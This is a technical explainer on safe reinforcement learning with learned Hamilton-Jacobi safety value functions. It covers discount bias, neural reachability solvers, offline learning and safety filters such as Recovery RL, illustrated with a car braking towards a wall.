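# Safe reinforcement learning with learned safety value functions, and its guarantees when the dynamics are wrong

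## Safe sets and safety value functions

Safe reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error while keeping the machine it controls away from failures such as collisions. One approach uses a task policy to pursue the goal and a separate safety value function to score each state by whether some choice of actions could still avoid failure from there. The idea comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that engineers have applied to aircraft autolanding and drone flight. Computing the function exactly is practical only for systems with a handful of variables, so researchers train a neural network to approximate it for larger ones. Safety then depends on how accurate the approximation is and how well the assumed physics matches the real machine.

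In reinforcement learning, a system occupies a state s (for a car, perhaps its position and speed). At each time step, a rule called a policy maps the state to an action a, and the environment then produces a new state and a numerical reward. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards along a trajectory, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Training accounts for safety only if the designer includes it, most simply by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the system collides with something.

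### Why a collision penalty is not enough

A penalty for failure arrives after the mistake that caused it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) give the example of a car that will hit a pedestrian even if it brakes immediately. They call such a state irrecoverable. An engineer can usually list the failures, but listing the irrecoverable states requires knowing the system's dynamics. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action can violate no constraint now and still make a later failure unavoidable.

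Reinforcement learning does have a way to carry the penalty backwards, because the return at a state includes what happens later. The penalty just has to be large enough to outweigh, after discounting, whatever reward the policy can collect in the meantime. Thomas and colleagues work out how large. Suppose that the reward per step lies between r and R, that a failed system stays failed and pays a cost C on every step from then on, and that every irrecoverable state leads to failure within H steps. Then the optimal policy takes a safe action wherever one exists, provided that

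C > (R − r)/γᴴ − R.

A car moving at 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs two seconds to stop, which is 100 steps for a controller that acts 50 times a second. With rewards between 0 and 1, C must then exceed about 1.7 if γ is 0.99, and about 37,600 if γ is 0.9.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for a one-off penalty. If the time to failure has an upper limit, any penalty above some finite threshold makes the optimal policy safe. The threshold grows exponentially with the ratio of the time to failure to the time scale of the discounting.

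Penalties can work, and Massiani and colleagues point to a benchmark where penalties beat more elaborate constrained methods. But the threshold depends on how long an irrecoverable state can take to fail, which can't be determined without knowing which states are irrecoverable. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that designers often cannot compute the threshold. Choosing a very large penalty to make sure it exceeds the threshold can impair exploration and make the numerical problem badly conditioned. Both theorems also describe the optimal policy, whereas training yields an approximate one. In addition, a learner without a model can learn about crashes only by crashing a few times.

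A return is a sum of rewards, so enough reward at other times can offset a collision unless the penalty is large enough to prevent this. A safety value function uses a minimum over time instead of a sum, so nothing that happens later can offset a collision.

### Dynamics, failure and the safe set

Write f for the dynamics, the rule that gives how the state changes under an action. In discrete time f(s, a) is the next state. In continuous time it is the rate of change, ds/dt. (The general theory also includes an adversarial disturbance, and the equations are simpler without one.)

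The failure set contains the states that count as failure. A margin function ℓ assigns each state a number, negative inside the failure set and positive outside it, such as the signed distance to the nearest obstacle. The sign is a convention that varies across the literature. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), uses positive values for violations, whereas *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, by Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026), uses them for safe states, which fits the word "margin" better.

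The safe set consists of the states from which some choice of actions avoids failure for the whole horizon. It is generally smaller than the set of states with a positive margin, because it excludes the irrecoverable ones.

The safe set is useful because a suitable policy can keep the system inside it. A set is forward invariant under a policy if every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it, and control invariant if some choice of actions can achieve this from every state in the set. Over an unlimited horizon, the safe set is the largest control invariant set that contains no failures, and some authors call it the viability kernel. A controller that only avoids entering a failure state on the next step may reach a state where no action avoids failure. This cannot happen to a controller that starts in the safe set and avoids leaving it, because every state in the set has at least one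 action that keeps the system there.

A 1942 theorem by Mitio Nagumo gives a local test for invariance that does not require simulating whole trajectories. Under some regularity conditions, a set is invariant if, at every point on its boundary, some action moves the system inward or along the boundary.

### The safety value function

The safe set answers a yes-or-no question. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability gets at it by way of a quantity, the safety value function:

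V(s) = max over controls of [ min over future times t of ℓ(sₜ) ], starting from s₀ = s.

V(s) is the lowest margin along the trajectory from s under the best possible control. If V(s) is positive, some sequence of actions keeps the system out of the failure set, and if it is negative, every sequence leads into that set.

A value of exactly zero means that, under the best control, the system just touches the obstacle. In *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) correct some errors in earlier theorems about this case. When the obstacle includes its own surface, touching it counts as failure, and the safe set for a finite horizon is exactly the set where V > 0. They add that practitioners need not worry about this.

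In discrete time V satisfies a Bellman equation, a relation between the value of a state and the values of the states that can follow it. The worst margin from now on is either the margin now or the worst margin later, whichever is lower, and the choice of action affects only what comes later. Hence

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }.

We can solve this equation by starting with V = ℓ and repeatedly replacing V with the right-hand side. After k iterations, V is the best achievable worst margin over the next k steps. V never increases from one iteration to the next, because adding a step can't raise the worst margin.

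V is not the equation's only solution. If the margin never drops below −5, the function that equals −5 everywhere is also a solution, since the minimum of ℓ(s) and −5 is always −5. The true V is the largest solution. Iteration that starts from ℓ converges to it from above, but iteration from another function may settle elsewhere. The update is not a contraction, so repeating it need not bring different starting guesses together. This is a problem for a neural network, whose starting guess is arbitrary. Both *λ-Reachability* (2026) and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) give the lack of contraction as the reason learning methods add a discount factor.

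The continuous-time version follows from letting the time step shrink. Over a short time Δ, the state moves by Δ·f(s, a), and V changes by roughly Δ·∇V(s)·f(s, a), where ∇V is the gradient of V. Substitute this into the Bellman equation, subtract V(s) from both sides, and drop the positive factor Δ, which does not affect whether the minimum is zero. The result is

0 = min{ ℓ(s) − V(s), maxₐ ∇V(s)·f(s, a) }.

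This is the Hamilton-Jacobi variational inequality for an unlimited horizon. With a finite horizon T, V also depends on the time t, ∂V/∂t is added to the second term, and the terminal condition is V(s, T) = ℓ(s). The Hamiltonian, maxₐ ∇V·f, is the fastest rate at which control can raise the value.

Both terms must be at least zero, so V never exceeds the present margin ℓ, and the best action can always keep V from falling. At least one must equal zero. Where the worst moment still lies ahead, V is below ℓ, so the best action can keep V constant but cannot raise it.

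The gradient also supplies a controller. The safest action at a state is the one that attains the maximum in the Hamiltonian (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017, in their tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*). V therefore provides both the safe set and a policy for staying in it.

### A car and a wall

For example, suppose a car is at distance d from a wall and driving towards it at speed v. The state is (d, v). The action a is the car's acceleration, which can be anywhere between −b (full braking) and +b, and a car that has stopped can stay stopped. In the dynamics, d falls at rate v and v changes at rate a. The margin is ℓ = d.

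Under full braking the car stops after v/b seconds, having covered v²/(2b) metres. Softer braking covers more ground. The distance to the wall shrinks until the car stops, so the lowest margin is the one at the end:

V(d, v) = d − v²/(2b).

With b = 5 m/s², a car at 10 m/s needs 100/10 = 10 metres to stop. If it starts braking 15 metres from the wall, it stops with 5 metres to spare, so V = 5. If it starts at 8 metres, V = −2. The margin is still 8 metres at that point, but even at full braking the car will hit the wall about 1.1 seconds later at roughly 4.5 m/s.

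The formula satisfies the variational inequality. The gradient of V is (1, −v/b), so V changes at the rate −v(1 + a/b). Full braking makes this rate zero, and any other action makes it negative while the car is moving. At 10 m/s, coasting reduces V by 10 metres per second, and braking at half strength reduces it by 5. The other term, ℓ − V, equals v²/(2b), which is never negative.

The Bellman iteration converges to the same values. If the car chooses an action once a second, the successive estimates of V from 15 metres at 10 m/s are 15, 7.5 and 5, and then stay at 5. From 8 metres at the same speed, they are 8, 0.5 and −2, and then stay at −2. A controller that looked only one second ahead would predict half a metre of clearance and wrongly classify the second state as safe.

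To picture the safe set, draw a chart with speed along the bottom and distance up the side. The boundary is a parabola that leaves the origin flat and then steepens:

| Speed (m/s) | Distance needed to stop (m) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 22.5 |
| 20 | 40 |

Every state above the curve is safe. The region between the curve and the horizontal axis contains the irrecoverable states, where the car has not yet hit the wall but can no longer avoid it. This region widens quickly with speed, because doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance. A car under full braking moves down and to the left along a copy of the parabola shifted up or down by V, and comes to rest V metres from the wall.

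### Control barrier functions

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is not the only source of functions like V. A control barrier function h is a function that is non-negative on a safe set and whose rate of decrease some allowed action can always keep within a set limit. The condition, at every state in the set, is

maxₐ ∇h(s)·f(s, a) ≥ −α(h(s)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A common choice is α(h) = κh for a positive constant κ. At the edge, where h = 0, the condition allows no decrease at all, which is Nagumo's test. Further inside, h may fall, but no faster than in proportion to its own size, so a system that respects the limit can approach the edge without crossing it. This makes h convenient for a safety filter, a component that corrects a policy's unsafe actions.

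For the car, let h = V and κ = 1 per second. At 10 m/s and 30 metres from the wall, V is 20 and the car may accelerate at up to the full 5 m/s². At the same speed but 20 metres from the wall, it may coast but not speed up. At 15 metres it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 10 metres it must brake at the full 5 m/s².

The plain distance, h = d, is not a valid barrier function. It falls at rate v whatever the driver does at that instant, so when a fast car is close to the wall, no action keeps the decrease within the limit. The function h = d − v²/5 is valid. It corresponds to brakes half as strong as the real ones, so a car at 10 m/s must be at least 20 metres from the wall. This makes it conservative, meaning that it excludes some states that are in fact safe, which at this speed are those between 10 and 20 metres from the wall.

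The main practical difference between control barrier functions and V is that a system can have many control barrier functions, most of them covering only part of the largest safe set, and there is no standard method for finding one. V is unique once the designer has fixed the dynamics and the margin function, and it identifies the whole of that set. Where V is differentiable, it satisfies the barrier condition inside the safe set for every choice of α, because the variational inequality guarantees an action that stops V from falling.

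V is often not differentiable everywhere. For example, the distance to the nearer of two walls has a kink, and therefore no gradient, midway between them. In *Viscosity CBFs*, Hirsch, Fernández Fisac and Herbert (2025) weaken the barrier condition so that, at a kink, the inequality must hold for every smooth function that touches h from above. Under this definition, a function qualifies for every α exactly when using it as the margin function produces a safety value function identical to it at every horizon. A V that has converged to its infinite-horizon form has this property.

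### The limits of exact computation

V has a formula for the car, but not for most systems. The standard method for those is to solve the variational inequality numerically at each point of a grid over the state space. This gives an approximation that converges to the true V as the grid gets finer.

The number of points grows exponentially with the number of variables, a problem control theorists call the curse of dimensionality. With 51 points per variable, the car needs 51² = 2,601 points, a problem with three variables needs about 133,000, one with four needs 6.8 million and one with six needs 17.6 billion. Storing V once in single precision would take 70 gigabytes for six variables and about 476 million gigabytes for a drone model with ten. Each additional variable multiplies the work by at least 51.

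Faster hardware has helped only modestly. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, wrote a solver for graphics processors that recomputes V in 9 milliseconds for a standard three-variable problem in which one aircraft evades another. That is fast enough to run inside a robot's control loop. A four-variable pursuit problem took 16 milliseconds on a coarse grid of 31 points per variable, and 0.22 seconds with 51 points per variable. They state that the exponential scaling remains and that "we only move the constants", and they recommend other tools above four variables.

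Tonkens and colleagues say grid methods are usually limited to fewer than six state variables, and Ganai and colleagues say the largest practical deployments have six. Some larger systems can be handled because their equations split into smaller parts that can be solved separately, as with a ten-variable drone model that Bansal and colleagues describe. But not all systems can be split this way, and even two cars on an open road, each with a position, a heading and a speed, have eight variables.

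A neural network does not store a value for every grid point, so its size need not grow exponentially with the number of variables. Ganai and colleagues list learned reachability methods tested on state spaces of up to 112 variables, built from lidar readings. However, the network lacks the grid's assurance of convergence, and Weekly and Bayen describe a learned value function as fast to query but harder to certify.

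## How a safety value function is learned

A grid solver updates V at every point on its grid, while a neural network is fitted only to the targets its designer supplies at sampled states. If the designer has a simulator or a real machine, its transitions can be used as targets for ordinary reinforcement learning. If the designer has a formula for the dynamics, the network can be trained on the Hamilton-Jacobi equation itself. Sometimes the designer has only a log of past operation. The choice of targets matters because some make irrecoverable states look safe.

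### The discounted safety Bellman equation

Learning from transitions starts with the Bellman equation V(s) = min{ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a))}. Replacing V with the right-hand side is a contraction if it multiplies the largest difference between any two functions by at most some fixed factor below 1. If so, by Banach's fixed-point theorem, the equation has exactly one solution, and repeating the replacement converges to it from any starting guess.

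The undiscounted operation is not a contraction. Any constant at or below the lowest margin also solves the equation, so applying the operation to two such constants leaves the difference between them unchanged.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, fixed this by mixing in some of the present margin:

V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }.

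One can read γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step. If it ends now, only the present margin counts.

The proof that this is a contraction takes a few lines. Let V and W be two functions that differ by at most D at any state. At a given state s, let v be the best next value under V and w the best next value under W. The action that attains v has a W-value of at least v − D, so w ≥ v − D, and by symmetry v ≥ w − D. Taking the minimum of each with the same number ℓ(s) cannot move them further apart, and the term (1 − γ)ℓ(s) cancels. The updated functions therefore differ at s by

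γ |min{ℓ(s), v} − min{ℓ(s), w}| ≤ γ |v − w| ≤ γD.

Each round of updates multiplies the remaining error by γ or less. In the worst case, cutting the error a hundredfold takes 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 459 rounds at γ = 0.99.

For learning, it helps to score actions as well as states:

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) },

where s′ is the state that follows. Computing this target takes a recorded transition and its margin, and no formula for f. A network trained this way is called a safety critic. Fisac and colleagues checked the results of Q-learning against analytic and numerical solutions, and learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, three times the practical limit for grids. The equation is still in use, for example in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026).

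### What the discount costs

Suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable failure n steps ahead, and −1 from then on. The true V is −1 at all of these states. In the discounted equation, the failed state has value −1 and the state just before it has (1 − γ) − γ = 1 − 2γ. Every further step back mixes in a little more of the present margin of 1, which gives

V = 1 − 2γⁿ.

This value becomes positive once γⁿ drops below one half. At γ = 0.99 that happens at n = 69, so the equation labels every irrecoverable state 69 or more steps from failure as safe. For a controller that acts 50 times a second, 69 steps is about 1.4 seconds.

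Discounting also gives the wrong sign for the car in front of the wall. When the car is 8 metres from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, its true value is −2. With 50 decisions a second and γ = 0.99, its discounted value is about +0.7, because the early margins, from when the car is still well short of the wall, receive most of the weight. At γ = 0.999 the discounted value is about −1.7, which has the right sign.

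The error always goes in this direction because (1 − γ)ℓ + γ min{ℓ, x} is never smaller than min{ℓ, x}, so the discounted solution is never below the true V. The exact discounted solution therefore never labels a safe state unsafe, and its only errors are labeling irrecoverable states safe. A safety method should instead err toward labeling safe states unsafe.

The usual remedy is to raise γ towards 1 during training, which gradually loses the contraction property. Another is to make the failure label larger in magnitude than the safe one. With labels of +1 for safe and −9 for failure, a state n steps before failure has value 1 − 10γⁿ. At γ = 0.99, the first mislabelled state is then 230 steps before failure, compared with 69 when the labels have equal magnitude.

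*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if every irrecoverable state fails within some fixed number of steps, a large enough γ gives the safety value the right sign in all of those states. The required γ depends on that number of steps, which is unknown and also determines how large a collision penalty has to be.

### Operators that move the discount elsewhere

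Several 2026 papers try to keep the contraction without the bias. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, discount the margins themselves, so that a margin t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its size. For a single step the update becomes

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), γ maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }.

Multiplying by γᵗ does not change a number's sign, so a negative margin at any future time makes the value negative for every γ. The update is still a contraction, because γ multiplies the only term that contains V. El-Hajj and colleagues prove the results for reaching a target and state that the case of avoiding one is analogous. They also test avoidance on a simulated car that moves at constant speed around an obstacle, and the boundary their network learned matches the one from an undiscounted grid solution.

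Discounting shrinks the values. An irrecoverable state 500 steps from failure has a value of −0.007 at γ = 0.99. A safe state has a value of exactly zero, because the value is the greatest lower bound of its discounted margins, which fall towards zero over an unlimited horizon. The function therefore no longer measures how much clearance remains, and a fitting error of 0.01 can flip its sign. Wang and Zhang (2026) raise this objection in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* and expect the problem to grow with the horizon.

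*λ-Reachability* looks further ahead before it uses the network's estimate. For each update, it draws a random number of steps n, with mean 1/(1 − λ), and takes the lowest margin on the recorded trajectory over those steps. With probability δⁿ, it also includes the network's value at the state where the segment ends. The contraction factor is the average of δⁿ. At λ = δ = 0.99, the settings in the paper's main experiments, it is about 0.5, so errors shrink far faster than under one-step discounting.

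Some bias remains. The solution is exact only as λ approaches 1, and below that it errs towards "safe", as the 2019 equation does. Solving the worked case under each rule gives the following values, all of which should be −1:

| Steps to failure | One-step discount, γ = 0.99 | Discounted margins, γ = 0.99 | Random look-ahead, λ = δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.81 | −0.90 | −0.99 |
| 50 | −0.21 | −0.61 | −0.82 |
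| 100 | +0.27 | −0.37 | −0.46 |
| 200 | +0.73 | −0.13 | +0.20 |

With random look-ahead, the sign is first wrong at 167 steps. When λ = 0, the rule is on average the same as the 2019 equation with γ = δ.

*λ-Reachability* reports tests on simulated humanoid robots. On flat ground, a critic trained with the 2019 equation classified 49% of irrecoverable states as safe, compared with 0.2% for the new critic. With balls flying at the robot, the figures were 60% and 6%. Discount bias may not explain the whole gap. One-step updates also carry information about a failure back only one step at a time, and the paper attributes the baseline's results to this slow spread.

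*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* learns the task and safety together. It keeps the 2019 discount, so its safe set is exact only in the limit as γ goes to 1.

All of these proofs assume that V is a table in which each state's entry can be set independently. A neural network must instead fit the updated values with a limited family of functions, and updating followed by fitting need not be a contraction. El-Hajj and colleagues leave convergence with networks as an open question.

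### Worst margin or probability of failure

Another kind of safety critic estimates how likely failure is. Let c be 1 if the present state is a failure and 0 otherwise. The critic satisfies

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q(s′, a′)],

where the average E runs over the possible next states s′ and over the actions a′ that the policy takes there. At a failure the value is 1, and nothing that happens afterwards matters. Without discounting, the probability that the policy ever fails solves this equation, but so does Q = 1 everywhere, so the discount again serves to single out one solution. With discounting, a certain failure n steps ahead counts as γⁿ. Recovery RL, a method that the next section describes, uses a critic of this kind.

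If the margin takes only the values +1 and −1, substituting V = 1 − 2Q turns the discounted safety equation for a given policy into the failure-probability equation, and the threshold V = 0 becomes Q = 0.5. Users of a failure-probability critic usually treat the threshold as a choice, and a lower one partly offsets the discount. If failure is certain, a threshold of 0.1 detects it up to 229 steps ahead at γ = 0.99, compared with 68 steps for a threshold of 0.5.

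The two critics differ when the margin measures distance from failure. A car that passes 20 centimetres from a wall has a low margin but does not fail, so a worst-margin critic learns from the near miss, while a failure-probability critic learns nothing until another run ends in a crash. But a designer can often say whether a state is a failure without being able to say how far from failure it is. Xue and colleagues consider this normal in practice and use two-valued margins.

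Randomness also affects worst-margin and failure-probability critics differently. Suppose an action leads to a worst margin of 5 metres nine times out of ten, and to a crash with a margin of −1 metre once. A worst-margin critic that averages over outcomes gives 4.4 metres, which looks safe, while an undiscounted failure-probability critic gives 0.1, the probability of a crash. The worst margin is easiest to interpret when the dynamics are deterministic, or when the critic assumes the worst disturbance instead of an average one.

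The maximum over actions in the equation makes V describe the best possible controller. Without it, V describes one particular policy and marks as safe only the states from which that policy avoids failure. This set lies inside the largest safe set and can be much smaller. For example, if the driver always brakes at half strength, the value for the car is d − v²/5, the conservative barrier function from the previous section.

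*λ-Reachability* estimates the worst margin of a fixed policy, and failure-probability critics usually describe a fixed policy too. Either kind can instead describe the safest possible policy. For example, Wang and Zhang define the largest safe set as the states where the lowest failure probability any policy can achieve is zero. A critic for one policy is easier to learn because it needs no search over actions, but its "safe" label holds only if that policy, or one at least as safe, takes over from that state. If the policy changes during training, the critic has to be updated as well.

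### Training on the Hamilton-Jacobi equation

If the designer has a formula for f, the network can do without sampled returns altogether. Bansal and Tomlin's *DeepReach* (2020) trains a network V(s, t) to satisfy the finite-horizon variational inequality. At a sampled state and time, automatic differentiation supplies ∂V/∂t and ∇V, and the residual is

min{ ∂V/∂t + maxₐ ∇V·f(s, a), ℓ(s) − V(s, t) }.

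The exact V makes the residual zero everywhere. The loss is the absolute residual plus a weighted term, |V(s, T) − ℓ(s)|, which penalizes the network for differing from the margin at the final time T. This second term is needed because a constant function can also have zero residual.

There is no discount here, and therefore no discount bias. The finite horizon and the known final values pin down the solution instead.

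Because the loss contains the gradient of V, the network has to approximate that gradient accurately as well as V itself. *Gait Switching and Enhanced Stabilization of Walking Robots with Deep Learning-based Reachability* (2024) points out that networks built from the common ReLU unit, which is linear on either side of a kink, represent gradients poorly. DeepReach uses sine functions instead.

Training starts at the final time T, where the network learns V = ℓ, and gradually extends the sampled times back towards the start, so each stage builds on one the network has already fitted. In a typical run, for a three-variable collision problem, *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) uses 65,000 random points per training step and a network with three layers of 512 units. According to *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), the computation needed depends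 mainly on how complicated V is, and much less on the number of state variables. The same paper describes a variant that builds the final condition into the network, for example by writing V as ℓ plus a correction that vanishes at time T.

The residual's weakness is that it is local. It compares slopes at one point and contains no information about whether a trajectory from there crashes. Information about the obstacle enters through ℓ and has to spread backwards through the fitted function, and errors spread with it.

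*Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) therefore adds labels from simulated trajectories. It generates them with model predictive control, which picks actions by simulating many candidate action sequences and keeping the best. Starting from a sampled state, the method tries random variations on the best sequence found so far and repeats this for several rounds. The worst margin along the best trajectory becomes a label for V at the starting state.

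If the simulation runs to the final time, such a label is conservative. Some sequence of actions achieved it in the model, so the true value is at least that high, apart from the error of simulating in discrete time steps. The true value can be higher if the search missed a better sequence. If the simulation stops early, the label also includes the network's value at the last state, along with any error in that value.

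*Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) describes three training phases. The network first fits the labels alone, then fits the labels and the residual together while the time window grows. The final phase reduces the number of unsafe states that the network classifies as safe. The procedure rebuilds the labels from time to time with the latest network.

*MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens et al., 2025) extends this to systems with an adversary, such as wind or a pursuing robot. Searching over both players' actions at once is hard, so the method searches over one player's actions while the other player follows the gradient of the current network. An adversary following the gradient takes the action that lowers V fastest, and a controller takes the one that raises it fastest. If the network is poor, the adversary following it plays badly, which makes the labels from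 the controller's search too optimistic. The method therefore builds a second dataset with the roles reversed, searching for the adversary's best attack and keeping the lowest margin. The network trains on both datasets, with no warm-up on labels alone, because the labels can't be generated until the network has a usable gradient.

The MADR paper tests the method on a pursuit game between two simulated robots. The game has only six variables, so the true unsafe set can still be computed on a grid. In the region measured, 7.51% of states were truly unsafe. MADR marked 7.82% as unsafe and plain DeepReach marked 4.60%, so DeepReach missed at least 39% of the unsafe set. The test also included ISAACS, a reinforcement-learning method based on the safety Bellman equation that trains a controller against a learned adversary. ISAACS marked only 0.37% of states as unsafe, so it missed at least 95%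 of the unsafe set. Training took 3.6 hours for MADR and 1.5 hours for DeepReach on one graphics card.

ISAACS had an overlap score of 0.928 with the true solution. About 92.5% of the region is safe, so a function that called every state safe would score 0.925 on the safe region. Overall accuracy is therefore a weak test of a safety value function when unsafe states are rare.

As *ConDR* (2026) observes, MADR's loss, like DeepReach's, treats positive and negative residuals alike, although only one sign is associated with classifying unsafe states as safe. ConDR's loss is one-sided, and a later section covers what that guarantees.

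### Learning from a fixed dataset

Sometimes there is no simulator or formula for the dynamics, and experimenting on the real machine is too dangerous. The only data available are transitions that an earlier controller, the behaviour policy, produced. The maximum over actions in the discounted equation is then a problem, because the dataset only includes outcomes for actions that the behaviour policy took. A network still returns values for untried actions, and the maximum tends to pick those that are too high by accident. No new experience comes in to correct them.

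The simplest fix is to drop the maximum over actions and use the next state recorded in the data. This gives the value of the behaviour policy, which may have controlled the system poorly.

Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, look for something in between. Their target for each recorded transition from s to s′ is

y = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), V(s′) },

and they fit V with an expectile loss. This is a squared error with weight τ where the target lies above the network's output and weight 1 − τ where it lies below. At τ = 0.5 the fit is the ordinary mean of the targets. As τ approaches 1, it approaches the highest target in the data.

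Suppose one in ten recorded actions at some state led to a target of +1 and the rest to −1. The mean target is −0.8, while the expectile is 0 at τ = 0.9 and about 0.83 at τ = 0.99. A high τ therefore raises the state's value toward that of a good escape that the behaviour policy seldom used, without evaluating any action outside the data.

This works if good actions caused the good outcomes. If a lucky gust of wind caused them, a high τ marks a dangerous state as safe. Tayal and colleagues acknowledge this problem and use an expectile instead of the plain maximum because of it.

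Xue and colleagues use a form of regression that deals with luck more directly. One network, Q(s, a), averages over the outcomes of each action, and a second, V(s), fits an expectile over the actions in the data. If the data includes enough similar states and actions, luck largely averages out before the selection among actions.

V-OCBF also learns a model of the dynamics but does not use it to train V, because training could again query the model on actions that the data do not cover. Instead, the safety filter uses the model at run time to predict how an action would change V. In an ablation by Tayal and colleagues, training V through the learned model made the controller less safe. The method keeps the 2019 discount and the bias it introduces.

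Wang and Zhang learn a sequence of sets instead of a value function. The first set contains every state that is not a failure. Each later set keeps the states from which some transition in the data leads, without a violation, into the previous set. After k rounds, a state should remain if the data support a way to stay safe for k more steps. Each round trains a new classifier on yes-or-no labels, so the targets do not fade with distance from the failure.

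A state excluded by mistake is never restored, and its exclusion can lead to others, because states that lead only to it are excluded next. The method therefore keeps any recorded state whose own trajectory stayed safe for long enough. Wang and Zhang prove that, if the dynamics are deterministic and the classifiers' errors are limited, the learned sets contain no state that is unsafe over their horizon and keep the states from which the behaviour policy had a high enough chance of staying safe.

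On a simulated car steering around a round obstacle, they compared their classifiers with the network version of El-Hajj and colleagues' operator and with FISOR, a 2024 method that applies the discounted equation and expectile regression to logged data:

| Method | Unsafe states called safe | Safe states called unsafe | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence of sets | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
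| Discounted margins (uses the known dynamics) | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |
| FISOR | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |

The discounted margins did well here despite the objection about shrinking values, but a single obstacle and a car that can turn quickly don't require a long horizon. FISOR's errors are all on the cautious side. Discounting can't explain this because it pushes values up. A more likely cause is the reliance on logged actions, which pushes values down because an expectile below the maximum still gives some weight to the behaviour policy's bad choices.

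Logs may also contain hardly any failures, because engineers stop a robot before it hits something. The recording then ends at a state that looks safe but from which the robot would have crashed without the intervention. If every margin in the data is positive, every target is positive too, and a network can fit them perfectly while classifying every state as safe.

Xue and colleagues fill the gap with outside knowledge from a large language model. The model receives a written description of the task and the safety rule, and writes a function that labels states as safe or unsafe, with instructions to be stricter than the rule. The researchers test this function on at most 100 known violations, all of which it should flag, and check that the share of ordinary data it flags stays within a set range. If the function fails, the language model gets the results and tries again.

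They then train several models of the dynamics on the log, simulate trajectories from recorded states while adding noise to the actions, and keep the trajectories that end in a violation. For simulated transitions, the training target uses the worst next state that any of the models predicts. This gives the network examples of failure without causing failures in the real system.

V-OCBF makes the opposite choice and keeps the model out of training. Which choice is reasonable depends on the log. If it already contains failures, a model mostly adds its own errors, but if it contains none, a model can supply them. Xue and colleagues show that the assurance of flagging an irrecoverable state weakens as the model's error multiplied by the number of steps to failure grows. The strict labelling function helps by placing the simulated failure earlier, which reduces the number of steps. But because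 the network learns from simulated crashes, any mismatch between the model and the real system is already present in V before anyone uses it.

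## How a safety value function constrains a reinforcement-learning policy

A safety value function can constrain a policy at run time or during training. At run time, it serves as a safety filter that either switches to another controller or corrects the policy's proposed action. During training, it can form part of the objective or determine which logged actions the policy should imitate.

### Switching to a fallback

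A switching filter needs two controllers. The nominal policy pursues the task, and the fallback policy takes the safest action that the value function can identify. At every time step:

1. The nominal policy proposes an action a.
2. The filter computes the value of taking it, either from a critic as Q(s, a) or from the dynamics as V(f(s, a)).
3. If the value reaches a threshold, the system executes a. Otherwise it executes the fallback policy's action.

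Suppose the nominal policy always lets the car coast towards the wall at 10 m/s, the threshold is zero, and the filter acts 50 times a second. Each step of coasting lowers V by 0.2 metres. The filter does nothing until the car is about 10 metres from the wall and then brakes at full strength, so the car stops just short of the wall. With a threshold of 2 metres, it would brake at about 12 metres and stop 2 metres from the wall.

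*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a similar component, called a shield, that is built from a simplified model of the environment instead of a value function. A shield can override the policy's action or give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from.

The filter can also check an action by simulation. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that simulates the proposed action followed by a series of fallback actions, and accepts the action only if the trajectory reaches a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. On two simulated driving tasks with five training runs each, this version had no violations during training. A version that relied on the learned value had some violations, but fewer than either of the two baselines without a filter. Simulation protects against errors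 in V only if the simulator matches the real machine.

### Recovery RL step by step

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) presents a complete learning method based on switching, for systems with unknown dynamics. Its safety critic estimates a discounted probability of failure, so a high value means danger.

Before the robot attempts its task, the method trains the critic and a recovery policy on recorded transitions that include failures. The robot need not be attempting the task in these recordings. For the navigation tasks, the researchers started the robot in random places and steered it into the nearest obstacle. The datasets held between 6,000 and 20,000 transitions. The dataset for a maze task had 10,000, of which 1,163 contained failures. The dataset for a task of lifting one block without toppling others had 20,000, of which 363 contained failures.

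The robot then learns the task. At every step:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. If the critic's value for that action is above a threshold ε, the robot executes an action from the recovery policy. Otherwise it executes the proposed action.
3. The method stores the outcome twice. The task policy's record contains the proposed action, the next state and the reward. The record for the critic and the recovery policy contains the executed action, the next state and whether a failure occurred.
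4. The method updates the task policy, the recovery policy and the critic from their records.

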